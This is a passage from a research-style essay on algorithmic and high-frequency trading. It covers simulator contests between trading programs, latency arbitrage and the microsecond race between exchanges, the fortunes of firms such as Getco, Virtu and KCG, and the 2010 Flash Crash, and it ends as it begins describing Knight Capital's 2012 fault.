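Chen and Tai's evidence supports adaptation more clearly than depth. The learner with a pool of 5 ended up with rules about as short as possible, and won by continually replacing them. With a pool of 50, it developed more complicated rules and used the most complicated ones against the strongest opponents. Chen and Tai could not rule out that some of this complexity came from "code bloat", the tendency of bred programs to accumulate useless parts.

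Dewhurst, Li and colleagues (2019) reached a similar result with neural networks in *Evolving ab initio trading strategies in heterogeneous environments*. They placed randomly initialised networks in markets with six fixed types of trader, such as market makers and trend followers. After each generation, they picked 17 networks at random, kept one that was usually among the most profitable, and replaced the other 16 with mutated copies of it. The markets were batch auctions, which collect orders over an interval and match them together, so traders had little to gain from reacting first.

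The networks lost money at first but quickly became the dominant type. Each was small, with 383 adjustable numbers that evolution had set in advance, and reacted to the latest changes in prices, orders and its own holdings without searching through future moves. The best networks were also profitable when Dewhurst and colleagues tested them on past currency prices, though the networks' orders could not move the market in that test.

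Language models may shorten the time a program needs to learn to trade. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) found that one traded well from the first rounds of a simulated electricity market. But in a negotiation tournament in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest specialised programs and won none.

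### Counting the microseconds

In most of the simulators behind AA's reputation, the market did not change while a program calculated. Each trader got one turn per time step, however long its calculation took. *Fools Rush In* instead let programs act in proportion to their measured speed. If one program takes half as long as another, the simulator enters its name in the draw twice and the other's once, so it acts twice as often. The slower program can still be drawn first.

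The measured times were 9.5 microseconds for AA and 6.9 for the Shaver, so the Shaver acted about 138 times for every 100 actions by AA. The test market had equal numbers of each program and a steady equilibrium price, the conditions under which AA had built its reputation. AA made significantly more profit when both programs acted equally often, but the Shaver made significantly more at the measured speeds.

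A gap of 2.6 microseconds was enough to reverse the result, but a good engineer might close it. The simulator runs in Python, a fairly slow programming language, and nobody had tried very hard to make AA fast. A firm with a clever but slow strategy would rewrite the code or buy better hardware before it gave up the strategy, so the experiment is better evidence of how much running time can matter than of which strategy is better. Most of the other pairs in the experiment showed no significant difference at their measured speeds.

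Being faster sometimes reduced a trader's profit. In a simpler version of the experiment, every trader acted once per time step, but the faster ones usually went first. Shaver earned more against Giveaway when it was slower, because Giveaway had already posted its limit prices. In markets where everyone used AA, fast buyers did better than slow ones, but fast sellers did worse. Prices in those markets tended to fall towards equilibrium from above, so buyers gained by rushing for the few good deals, while sellers gained by waiting for better bids.

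Rollins and Cliff (2020), in *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, ran the programs simultaneously. In their simulator, every trader has its own thread, a separate stream of computation, and all threads get about the same amount of processor time. A fast program may finish one order and start on the next while a slow one is still working out its first. The exchange processes orders in the sequence they arrive.

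The old ranking no longer held. ZIP now beat AA by 5,117 sessions to 4,383. ZIC chooses a price with one line of code, but it beat GDX, which IBM's researchers had built on a statistical model and forward planning, by 5,199 sessions to 4,300.

The mixture of traders mattered here too. GDX and ZIC each beat the other when in the minority, which is what coexistence requires. AA likewise beat ZIP only while AA was uncommon. Vach had found the reverse, that AA did best when it was common, so even the direction of this effect seems to depend on the simulator and on which other traders are in the market.

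*Methods Matter* extended the comparison to all six programs and 1.14 million sessions. Each market had 20 buyers and 20 sellers, and each pair of programs met in 19 different proportions. The table shows how often the first program in a pair made more profit per trader than the second. The first column of results comes from the old kind of simulator, and the other two from the threaded one.

| Pair | Market waits, steady equilibrium | Real time, steady equilibrium | Real time, moving equilibrium |
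|---|---|---|---|
| AA against Shaver | 54% | 56% | 62% |
| AA against ZIP | 71% | 65% | 49% |
| AA against GDX | 60% | 51% | 46% |
| GDX against ZIP | 83% | 45% | 26% |
| GDX against Giveaway | 65% | 41% | 29% |
| GDX against Shaver | 40% | 79% | 86% |

GDX easily beat ZIP and Giveaway when the market paused for it to compute and lost to them in real time, as expected if speed is rewarded. But GDX, by far the slowest of the six, beat the quick and simple Shaver much more often in real time than when it had as much time as it needed. One possible reason is that Shavers that act more often also outbid each other sooner, which leaves a slow GDX seller with a higher bid to accept.

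AA's win over the Shaver contradicts *Fools Rush In*, but the two experiments measured time differently. In the threaded simulator, each trader also has to read its messages and wait for its turn on the processor, which may mask a difference of 2.6 microseconds. The simulator's results also combine many proportions of traders instead of one. With a steady equilibrium price, AA beat all five of its rivals in real time. It lost to ZIP and GDX only when the price moved, and then no program beat all the others. AA's results are evidence against the claim, based on the Shaver's victory, that speed and simplicity defeat intelligence.

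Giveaway's success is easier to explain. It offers to trade at its limit price, so it makes nothing on the orders it leaves in the book, and all its profit comes from prices that other traders have posted. For example, a Giveaway buyer with a limit of $1.60 that meets a standing offer of $1.53 pays $1.53 and makes seven cents. Kaplan's program and the Shaver do well for similar reasons. All three depend on other traders that are better at finding prices, and a market made up only of such programs might work badly.

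### Toy markets and a handful of strategies

Nearly all of these contests, from Santa Fe to *Methods Matter*, share a basic design that limits what they can show about real trading. The experimenter tells each program what the asset is worth to it. This is a fair model of a broker who has to fill a client's order at a good price, but an investment fund has to estimate the value itself, and research and long horizons should help most with that task. Each program also only buys or only sells, so none of them has to manage a stock of shares as a market maker does.

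The programs are the ones that researchers chose to publish. *Methods Matter* notes that as automated trading became more profitable, anyone who found a better method had good reason to keep it secret. The public record may therefore omit the deepest and fastest strategies. Simulated reaction times of a few microseconds also only very roughly approximate real latency races, where distance to the exchange matters too.

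Studies of how trading strategies evolve have usually included only two to four strategies, partly because more are hard to plot. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* gets around this limit by describing a program whose strategy is set by a single number from −1 to +1. The program behaves like the Shaver at −1, ZIC at 0 and Giveaway at +1, and values in between produce a blend.

*Exploring Coevolutionary Dynamics of Competitive Arms-Races* used this dial to let traders adapt to one another. Each adaptive trader tries its current setting and a slightly altered copy, and keeps whichever earns more. In the simplest experiment, one buyer and one seller adapted while all the other traders stayed fixed. The buyer settled at about −0.75, most of the way to the Shaver, and the seller at about +0.75, most of the way to Giveaway. Selection therefore did not favour one kind of program,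 even in this tiny system. But every setting of the dial is a simple rule, so the experiment could not have produced a planner.

To get beyond this, the researchers began work on traders whose strategies can grow into programs of any length and complexity, which could allow strategic depth to evolve. By then they had run into a more basic problem. The whole state of a market with two adaptive traders can be plotted in two dimensions, so it is easy to see where the market is heading. A market with 50 would need 50 dimensions, and they concluded that they needed better tools to tell whether such a market was making progress.

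## The race for microseconds between exchanges

All the programs in these contests ran on one computer or one small network. On real exchanges, a program often has to act in one city on news from another. Economists have closely studied one such case, involving the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Futures on the index, which are contracts whose value depends on its level on a later date, trade in Chicago. SPY, a fund that holds the same companies' shares, trades in New York. When one price jumps, the other soon has to follow, and a firm that trades before the second price moves makes an almost certain profit.

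### One index in two cities

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) describes an afternoon in August 2011 when the price of S&P 500 futures jumped by roughly 2.5 index points at about 1:51:39. A share of a fund that tracks the index costs about a tenth of the index, so the jump made it worth about 25 cents more, but its price took another 40 or 50 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to catch up.

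When the futures price jumps in Chicago, market makers in New York try to cancel their out-of-date offers. Other firms try to buy at the old price first, which is called sniping, and sell futures in Chicago to lock in the difference. The exchange's computer handles one message at a time, so even if everyone reacts together, one message is handled first. If five equally fast firms see the jump and one of them owns the out-of-date offer, that firm's cancellation will arrive first only a fifth of the time. Otherwise, one of the other four will snipe the offer.

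In what economists call latency arbitrage, a trading firm profits by being the first to act on a price that its competitors can also see. None of the firms has inside information.

Prices usually move first in Chicago. Budish and colleagues found that a change in the futures price started 91% of these gaps. They suggest that some of the other 9% came from news about single companies, whose shares trade in New York. The economist John Cochrane (2014) adds that long-term investors naturally trade in New York, because the fund includes dividends and the futures do not.

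A person watching both prices would barely notice any of this. In 2011, the correlation between the two assets' price changes was 0.98 over one-minute intervals, where 1 means they move in perfect step. It was 0.69 over one second and 0.09 over 10 milliseconds.

### Cables, microwaves and chips

Until 2010, the cables between New York and Chicago zigzagged along railway tracks and around mountains, and a message took 16 milliseconds to make the round trip. That year, a company called Spread Networks completed a nearly straight cable, at an estimated cost of $300 million, that cut the round trip to 13 milliseconds. One industry observer said that anyone trading in both markets had to use the new cable to survive.

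By September 2013, Budish and colleagues were already calling the cable obsolete. Microwaves travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light travels through glass, and microwave links had cut the round trip to 10 milliseconds, then 9, then 8.5. Light takes about 4 milliseconds each way, so faster links could save little more than another half a millisecond on this route.

Firms also competed at both ends of the route. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) lists their methods as co-location, exchanges' own data feeds, trading rules built into hardware, and property beside exchanges and even on their roofs. It notes that traders measured the race in microseconds and even nanoseconds (billionths of a second), having used milliseconds only a decade earlier. In London in 2015, the fastest traders could respond to a message from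 the exchange in about 17 microseconds, while the exchange's own systems typically took about 150 to process an order.

The race continued after firms could save little more time on the route between Chicago and New York. In April 2021, a news report that Aquilina and colleagues at first took for an April Fools' joke described dedicated satellite links between markets in North America, Europe and Asia.

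### Shorter gaps, similar profits

To see what this spending achieved, Budish and colleagues collected every order-book message from 2005 to 2011 for the futures and for the fund on one New York exchange. They counted a gap whenever a trader could profit by buying one asset and selling the other at the quoted prices, after paying the spreads. Over the period, the gaps became much briefer but no less profitable.

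| | 2005 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a gap | 97 milliseconds | 7 milliseconds |
| Gaps lasting at least 50 milliseconds | Most | Almost none |
| Gaps lasting at least 10 milliseconds | Nearly all | Very few |
| Interval at which the price changes reach a correlation of 0.5 | 2,627 milliseconds | 142 milliseconds |
| Median profit per gap, in index points | About 0.08 | About 0.08 |

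The median profit stayed close to 0.08 points in the years between, except during the 2008 financial crisis, when it rose. A profit of 0.08 points is only about $4 per futures contract, but an average day had about 900 gaps, many of them large enough for several contracts. Budish and colleagues estimate that the gaps were worth about $75 million a year, after scaling up to include the other exchanges where the fund trades.

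The number of gaps varied widely from day to day, mostly with the total distance that the futures price travelled, which explained 88% of the variation. Budish and colleagues conclude that the opportunity is a constant feature of continuous trading, and that competition only raises the speed a firm needs to take it.

The constant profit per gap needs careful interpretation. Cochrane points out that it essentially measures how wide the gap was, regardless of how long it lasted. Profit per gap also leaves out what firms spent on cables and chips, so their net profit could have fallen while the gaps stayed just as wide. Budish and colleagues also dropped gaps worth less than 0.05 points, so the median could never have fallen far below 0.08.

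Their figures for length have the opposite bias. They left out gaps shorter than 4 milliseconds, because no signal could cross between the cities in time to use them. If such gaps became more common, length fell more steeply than the table shows.

### Why the prize does not shrink

Budish and colleagues explain the constant prize with a model that Budish (2023) reduces to two equations in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*. Suppose *N* equally fast firms trade a share whose true value everyone can see. One firm quotes a bid and an offer, each *h* cents from that value, so *h* is half the spread. The other *N* − 1 wait to snipe.

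Investors arrive *v* times a second to trade one share, and each pays the quoting firm *h*. News arrives *j* times a second and moves the value by *J* cents, which is more than *h*. One of the firm's two quotes is then out of date, and whoever trades against it gains *J* − *h*. Each firm is equally likely to be first, so their average incomes per second are:

sniping firm = *j*(*J* − *h*)/*N*

quoting firm = *vh* − *j*(*J* − *h*)(*N* − 1)/*N*

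Any firm can switch between the two jobs. If quoting paid better, snipers would start to quote and undercut the spread. If sniping paid better, nobody would quote until the spread grew wider. The two incomes must therefore be equal, which gives:

*vh* = *j*(*J* − *h*), or *h* = *jJ*/(*v* + *j*)

For example, if investors arrive three times a second and news moves the price by 2 cents once a second, *h* is 2/4, or 0.5 cents. Investors pay 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 cents a second, and out-of-date quotes are worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 cents a second to whoever wins the race. If there are five firms, the one that quotes collects 1.5 cents a second from investors and loses 1.2 cents to snipers, who win four-fifths of the races, so it keeps 0.3 cents. Each sniper wins a fifth of the races and also makes 0.3 cents a second.

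Firms will keep joining the race as long as it is profitable. Suppose the fastest traders can earn a total of 1.5 cents a second. If the technology costs each firm 0.3 cents a second, five firms will join and their profits will be zero. If a faster technology costs 0.5 cents, only three will join. Either way, the firms spend the whole 1.5 cents on speed, and investors pay for it.

The formula for *h* doesn't include the number of firms or their speed, so if every firm halves its latency, each gap closes sooner but the spread and the total prize stay the same. The data from Chicago and New York show this pattern. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. All five would keep their 0.3 cents if they agreed to spend nothing on speed, but one firm could then win every race by secretly buying a slightly faster connection.

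The model also implies that firms will post smaller offers. If a firm offers ten times as many shares, it loses ten times as much when a sniper takes them all, but few investors want to buy that many.

Strategic depth earns nothing in this model because Budish and colleagues assume that everyone learns the asset's exact value at the same moment. They chose this assumption to show that sniping would raise the spread even under the best possible conditions for market makers. Their remedy is to replace continuous trading with frequent auctions. The model therefore explains why firms pay so much for speed when a signal is obvious, but not how often real signals are that obvious.

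### Finding the losers

An ordinary record of an order book contains only the orders that changed the book. If two firms try to buy the same shares and one succeeds, the other's failed attempt isn't recorded, so a researcher can't tell whether there was a race.

Aquilina and colleagues got around this by using the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic, which the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, obtained through its legal powers. The data cover 350 large companies on 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to firms that came too late. A failed sniper typically receives a notice that its order has expired, because most snipers tell the exchange to fill an order immediately or cancel it. A market maker that reacts too slowly receives a notice that it is too late to cancel.

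To count as a race, an event had to meet four conditions:

1. At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book.
2. At least one of them was trying to trade, while the others could be trying either to trade or to cancel.
3. At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
4. The second message arrived so soon after the first that its sender could not have been reacting to the first one's result. This window was about 200 microseconds on average and never more than 500.

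Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the losing one but passed through the exchange's systems faster. The races in a typical share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, yet about 22% of the trading volume in these companies took place in them.

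Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and more than 80% of the losses. The most successful firm won 21% of races and was the first loser in another 18%. The second most successful won 18% and lost 27%. Evidently, the leaders were so close in speed that luck decided many of their races, and most other firms were too slow to compete.

The six leading firms used speed differently. Four mainly sniped, and in races they took about five times as much from other firms' quotes as other firms took from theirs. The other two provided more liquidity than they took. Overall, snipers won about 90% of races, and firms cancelling their quotes won only 10%.

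Slower participants had posted 58% of the quotes that firms hit in races, and they rarely tried to cancel them. According to an extension of the model, they could still afford to quote. In the example with five firms, a slow firm quoting at the same half-spread of 0.5 cents collects 1.5 cents a second from investors and loses all of it to snipers, but it breaks even because it spends nothing on speed. Slow and fast firms can therefore coexist, although the model doesn't cover whether the slow ones are any cleverer.

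The average race was worth about £2. Latency arbitrage cost £53 for every £1 million traded outside races. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating it would cut the spreads investors pay by about 17%.

They put the annual total at about £60 million for UK shares and roughly $5 billion for shares worldwide. They estimate $7 billion for 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy. These totals leave out futures, currencies and government bonds. In 2023, Budish said the race was still going on and put its value at "on order of $10bn's per year".

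### How solid are the numbers?

Thousands of messages arrive every day, so some will land close together by chance, but too few to explain most of the London races. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that if messages arrived at random, two relevant ones would fall within 200 microseconds of each other only 1.4 times a day in an average share among the largest 100. Even if the whole day were as busy as its busiest half-hour, and the window were 500 microseconds, there would be about 13 such cases a day, compared with the 537 races they found. This is evidence against a claim made in 2016 by the head of a lobby group for HFT firms, who called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth".

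The choice of window is a more serious problem. A longer window includes races between firms with very different technology, but may also include firms that were reacting to something else. The results change a lot:

| Window | Races per day in each of the 100 largest companies | Share of volume | Cost in basis points | Possible saving on trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.22 | 7% |
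| Main method (about 200 on average) | 537 | 21% | 0.53 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.92 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 1.31 | 42% |

Races are common under any of these definitions, but their cost varies by a factor of six. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion a year and is based on nine weeks of trading in one country. Profits there closely tracked trading volume, which makes it more reasonable to apply the same rate elsewhere.

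Another objection is that about a fifth of race winners had made a loss one second after the race, which is odd if the profit was supposed to be obvious. Some of these events might not have been races. But when Aquilina and colleagues counted only those in which at least five participants acted within 50 microseconds, 11% of the winners still had a loss after one second. Five firms are unlikely to act that close together by chance. More probably, they all acted on a signal that is usually right but sometimes wrong.

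The profits are also estimates. Aquilina and colleagues compared the price in each race with the midpoint between the bid and the ask ten seconds later, and did not track what the firms did with their shares. A firm that had to pay the spread again to close its position would have earned less. Aquilina and colleagues reply that snipers often post quotes too, so they can sell by waiting for a buyer.

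Other errors lead to an undercount of races. A firm may see that it is too late and send nothing, leaving no failed message to find. The lobbyist was wrong about how widespread the races are, but, as Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge, the cost is small enough that ordinary savers need not worry about it.

### How much did a racing program need to know?

Budish and colleagues found the price gaps between Chicago and New York with a simple rule. It subtracts ten times the fund's price from the futures price and compares the result with its recent average. If the difference is greater than the cost of trading, the trader buys the cheaper asset and sells the more expensive one. In 99.99% of cases, the prices realigned within a short time. The rule requires no model of other traders and almost no looking ahead.

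A firm that used the rule with real money would also need to know whether its orders were likely to arrive in time. It might buy the fund immediately but sell the futures by posting an offer and waiting, which could earn half the spread instead of paying it. This small two-step plan could go wrong if the price moved back.

Many other races are just as simple. Budish lists hundreds of closely linked pairs, including futures and funds for gold, oil and coffee. When the same share trades on several exchanges, a program only needs to notice that two prices differ. Firms also race to respond to public news and to be first in the queue at a new price.

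Donald MacKenzie's 2021 history of the move to electronic trading discusses several standard types of signal that HFT firms use. Aquilina and colleagues describe some as close to pure arbitrage and others as more statistical. The losing races in London fit the more statistical kind, since a firm has to estimate how reliable a noisy signal is before deciding whether to act on it.

Some races also depend on a judgement about other traders. Suppose an investor's program is buying shares and posts a bid very close to the lowest offer. Selling to that bid is a mistake if the investor knows something other traders don't, but it is a good trade if the program is only working through a large order, and several firms may race to make it. Aquilina and colleagues found that about 12% of races followed a price change of this kind. These races had fewer cancellations than usual, and a larger share of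 the quotes came from slower participants. To win them, a firm needs at least a crude model of who is behind an order.

Racing is also only part of what these firms do. The head of Virtu, a large HFT firm, said in 2014 that about 51% or 52% of its trades were profitable. In the London races, about 80% of winners at least broke even after one second. A firm with an advantage as slight as Virtu's has to find it in the data and trade on it many times.

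The time limit left room for some calculation, since the adaptive program AA needed only 9.5 microseconds in the simulations. But an extra 9.5 microseconds would have lost many of the London races, which gave firms another reason to do their thinking beforehand. Budish describes skilled people as perhaps the most important ingredient of the race, alongside the cables and chips, and so do Aquilina and colleagues. Some of those people study signals and others work on reducing delays, but neither source gives figures for how firms divide their money between the two.

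## What happened to the fastest firms

Six firms won most of the London races, but nine weeks of data is too little to show whether speed stayed profitable. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) followed 16 HFT firms from 2010 to 2014. It used the Swedish financial regulator's records of every trade in the shares of 25 large companies, including who bought and who sold. All 16 firms traded internationally and none had its headquarters in Sweden, so the findings probably hold in other markets.

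### What first place was worth

Outsiders can't see how quickly a firm's computers react, so Baron and colleagues inferred it from the firm's trades. They looked for cases where somebody traded against a firm's standing order and, less than a second later, the firm took another trader's standing order in the same share on the same exchange. For each firm and month, they found the reaction time that only one in a thousand of its reactions beat, and ranked the firms by it.

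The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. The top five firms averaged more than 1,280 microseconds in 2010 but had nearly caught up with the leader by 2014. The average for all firms stayed at about 25,000 microseconds, and only about half reacted at anything like the leaders' speed.

| Rank by speed in a given month | Average revenue per day (Swedish kronor) |
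|---|---|
| Fastest | 50,984 |
| Second to fifth | 26,345 |
| Outside the top five | 10,894 |

These figures are adjusted for differences in how the firms traded and how much they held. The top figure is only about $6,500, but it covers just 25 stocks in one country. Once Baron and colleagues accounted for a firm's speed rank, its reaction time had no clear effect on revenue. A firm that halved its latency gained little if its rivals did the same, as Budish and colleagues' model of the race implies.

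The fastest firms earned about as much per krona traded as the slower ones, but made more money because they traded more. Baron and colleagues conclude that the leaders did not process information more accurately, which is evidence against the top firms having won through better prediction. Careful risk control was associated with higher revenue. Firms that let large holdings build up during the day, relative to their trading, earned much less. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with 21,008 kronor less revenue per day, almost as much as the gap between the first-place firm and the next four.

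Fast firms might have earned more because they were well run, rather than because they were fast. To check, Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions, in March 2011 and September 2012, when the Stockholm exchange offered a faster connection and some firms overtook others. Three firms rose in the ranking and four fell. Those that rose improved more than those that fell on all five measures of performance, though the difference in revenue per krona traded could easily have been chance. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but the result is consistent with the five years of rankings.

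Success also tended to last from one month to the next. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was typically 0.63 standard deviations above average in the next. The figure was only 0.24 from one day to the next, probably because luck matters more over a day.

Firms new to a share did worse than established ones. Baron and colleagues counted a firm as new for its first three months of trading a share. New firms earned 1,900 kronor a day less than established ones in the first month and 3,050 less in the second, and they were slower by 44 and 135 milliseconds. Each day in the first month, they also had an extra 1.4% chance of quitting the share, which adds up to about one in four over 21 trading days. Quitting one share is much less serious than closing down, however, and some of these "new" firms had traded other shares for years.

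Revenue was about as concentrated as if three equal firms had shared all of it, and this did not change over the five years. Baron and colleagues calculated the concentration day by day, so some of it reflects whichever firms happened to have a good day. Firms traded more but earned less on each krona traded, so total HFT revenue in Sweden rose only slightly over the period.

### A few strategies shared by many firms

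Boehmer, Li and Saar (2017), in *The Competitive Landscape of High-Frequency Trading Firms*, asked whether HFT firms all used the same strategies. They studied Canadian regulatory data on 31 firms over 30 trading days in 2010 and 2011. The firms' code was secret, so the researchers compared when and where each firm posted orders, cancelled them and traded. They then looked for shared strategies using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds patterns common to many series of data.

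Boehmer and colleagues found three strategies. One looks like arbitrage between exchanges, one like market making and one like betting on short-term price movements, though they stress that these labels are only suggestions. The 14 firms that followed these strategies sent 96% of all HFT messages and did 79% of HFT trading. The other 17 firms did 21% of the trading with less than 4% of the messages, or about a seventh as many messages for the same volume. This suggests that many firms made money in other ways, without posting and cancelling orders as often.

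Because firms shared a small number of strategies, a firm could lose business to others that traded in much the same way, as seems to have happened to Getco. The shared strategies do not prove that the programs were simple, since two firms that respond to the same events may use very different models to decide how to respond.

### Getco, Knight and Virtu

Two former floor traders founded Getco in Chicago in 1999, and it became an early leader in speed. Its profit peaked at $430.4 million in 2008, according to Fox Business' *High-Speed Trader Getco Reveals 82% Dive in Profits*. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from GETCO's *Consolidated Financial Statements*.

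| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading revenue | 865.0 | 893.3 | 526.2 |
| Pay and benefits | 222.1 | 244.9 | 161.4 |
| Co-location and data lines | 55.2 | 81.4 | 84.1 |
| Net income | 161.9 | 162.7 | 16.2 |

In 2012, Getco's trading revenue fell by $367 million. Pay and exchange fees fell with it, but spending on co-location and data lines rose by less than $3 million, going from 9% of trading revenue to 16%. Getco had to pay for speed even when trading brought in less, but the increase was too small to be the main reason its profit collapsed.

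The accounts also indicate how a fast firm divided its spending. Getco spent four times as much on people as on co-location and data lines in 2010, and still nearly twice as much in 2012. Pay included bonuses and shares in the firm. Getco clearly paid for a lot of skill, but the accounts do not separate staff who studied markets from those who worked on reducing delays, so they do not show how much of it went into offline research.

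Pay matters for the Swedish results too. Baron and colleagues argue that revenue is a good guide to profit, partly because public accounts show high profit margins at five HFT firms. They calculate a margin of 37.5% for Getco in 2012, but without deducting pay. Getco's income before tax was 5% of its trading revenue.

Getco blamed its decline on stronger competition and quiet markets. Its share of US stock trading fell from about 19% in 2009 to about 3% in the second quarter of 2013, according to Themis Trading's *Some Things We Learned From The GETCO 8-K* (2013), a blog post by a broker that has long criticised high-frequency trading. Quiet markets cannot easily explain the lost market share, because they reduce trading for everyone. Either rivals took the business or Getco gave some of it up. By then, Getco had begun to develop what it called mid-frequency strategies, which held positions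 for longer.

Virtu did much better in the same quiet years. Its trading revenue rose from $449 million in 2011 to $582 million in 2012 and $758 million in 2015, according to the accounts that Baron and colleagues collected. Part of the first increase came from its 2011 merger with another trading firm, Madison Tyler. But Virtu also traded in a wide range of markets, so it depended less on US shares.

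Getco, an early leader in the speed race, beat Virtu in the bidding for Knight Capital, a large US broker and market maker that a software fault had nearly bankrupted in August 2012. Getco's offer was worth about $1.4 billion. Getco and Knight merged to form KCG in July 2013, ending Getco's 14 years as an independent firm. KCG's trading revenue fell from $410.8 million in the first half of 2016 to $270.5 million in the first half of 2017, according to accounts filed by Virtu Financial (2018). Virtu bought KCG in July 2017.

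### From $7 billion to $1 billion, and what came after

The consultancy TABB Group estimated that HFT firms' revenue from US shares peaked at $7.2 billion in 2009. 24/7 Wall St.'s *High-Frequency Trading Profits Crushed … but Danger Remains Unchecked* (2013) gives TABB's figure for 2012 as $1.8 billion, and Business Insider's *The fastest traders on Wall Street are in trouble* gives $1.1 billion for 2016. Markets Media reported that TABB expected $900 million for 2017.

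HFT firms need prices to move. In a calm market there are fewer out-of-date quotes to snipe, and market makers earn narrower spreads. The VIX, an index of the volatility that investors expect in US shares, was very high in the 2008 crisis and averaged only 10.3 in July 2017. Competition also reduces revenue. Deutsche Bank Research's *High-frequency trading reaching limits* reports that average profit per share traded halved between 2009 and 2015, while the cost of keeping up with rivals rose significantly.

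It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to each cause. Getco's shrinking market share is the best evidence for competition, but Getco is only one firm. Sweden is a partial counterexample, because total HFT revenue held up there even as new firms entered and latency fell. The size of the fall is also uncertain. TABB's estimates show HFT revenue falling 85%, while Deutsche Bank's show revenue per share only halving. For both to be right, HFT firms would have had to trade about 70% fewer shares, and total trading in US shares fell by much less than that. The true decline may well have been smaller than TABB's figures suggest.

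The business then recovered strongly, although the later figures cover far more than US shares. The research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2025) tracks non-bank trading firms in shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and cryptocurrency. It put their market-making revenue at $25.6 billion in 2024. Their total revenue, which includes profits from investing their own money, rose by 45% in 2025 (Crisil Coalition Greenwich, 2026).

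That total was $114 billion. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge as Jane Street and Citadel Securities drive record* (2026) reports that $30.2 billion of it came from market making and $84.3 billion from trading and investing on the firms' own account. The second figure includes gains in the value of stakes in private companies, which don't depend on how well a trading program works. Citadel Securities alone took in a record $12.2 billion from trading, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026).

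By November 2026, Citadel Securities had matched that record, and Hudson River Trading's revenue was up 74% for the first nine months of the year. Davies (2026), in *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026*, attributes these gains to "the right kind of volatility", meaning choppy markets with no strong trend. If volatility can raise revenue this much with so many firms competing, a lack of volatility probably explains a good deal of the earlier slump.

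### How the survivors broadened

The firms that prospered had mostly stopped relying on races in US shares and futures. Citadel Securities was the first non-bank to quote prices for interest rate swaps, contracts that exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones, according to *Flow market-maker of the year*, an award article on Risk.net. It has since built up its business with clients. When Virtu bought KCG, it acquired Knight's business of filling orders for small investors' brokers. The 2017 annual report of Virtu Financial (2018) puts the value of the better prices it gave these investors at over $300 million.

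Hudson River instead moved from trades lasting less than a second to positions it holds for days or weeks, according to AllMind's *In the Shadow of Jane Street and Citadel Securities, Hudson River Mints*, an automated summary of a news story. This takes more strategic depth, because a firm that holds shares for a week has to predict more than the next few price changes. Several of these firms have also spent heavily on machine-learning models.

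All this fits the idea that rewards shifted towards strategic depth once the leading firms were almost equally fast. But expanding into new markets also takes capital, licences and clients, which help a firm even if its programs get no cleverer. The TRADE's *NBLPs knock on the door, banks still own the house* quotes a Coalition Greenwich analyst who doubts that growth can continue at the 2025 rate.

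### The Flash Crash

In its share prospectus, which Baron and colleagues quote, Virtu reported only one losing day in 1,238. That is excellent evidence about ordinary days but much weaker evidence about rare disasters.

Suppose a program makes $300,000 a day but has a hidden fault, with a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of causing a $460 million loss. On average, it loses about $160,000 a day. Yet it has a 78% chance of avoiding that loss for a year of 250 trading days, and a 29% chance of avoiding it for 1,238 trading days. A fast program's profits can quickly show whether its usual trades work, but they can take years to reveal a fault like this.

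In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, trading rules that worked well every day produced a bad result together. According to the report that the SEC and the futures regulator published that September, an investment fund started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, in which the fund had also considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

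HFT firms were among the first buyers. They prefer not to hold large positions, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The report compares this to a game of hot potato.

All this trading made the market look busier than it was. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program that aims for 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in the next. If HFT firms pass contracts around until the total reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though there are no new buyers who want to keep them. At 2:45:28 the exchange paused trading for five seconds. The fall stopped, and prices soon began to recover.

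In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) compared the HFT firms' trading that day with their trading on the three days before. The firms traded the same way during the price collapse as at other times, and kept their holdings small throughout. Keeping holdings small is sensible for one firm, and it helped the firms in Sweden, but it cannot work for everyone when a large seller arrives. A program with a model of the other traders might have detected that its buyers were mostly other HFT programs, but ordinary trading gave firms little reason to build such a program.

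Explanations of the crash differ somewhat. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty to using a program that placed large orders and cancelled them before anyone could fill them, including on the day of the crash. Many other automated systems had stopped trading when prices moved too far, as their designers intended, which left fewer buyers in the market for shares. The crash did little to drive firms out of business. Getco made almost exactly as much in 2010 as in 2011.

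### Knight's 45 minutes

Knight's fault had been waiting for years. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm explains how it happened:

1. Knight's order router, the program that sent customers' orders to exchanges, included a function called Power Peg, which split a large order into smaller ones. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code in place.
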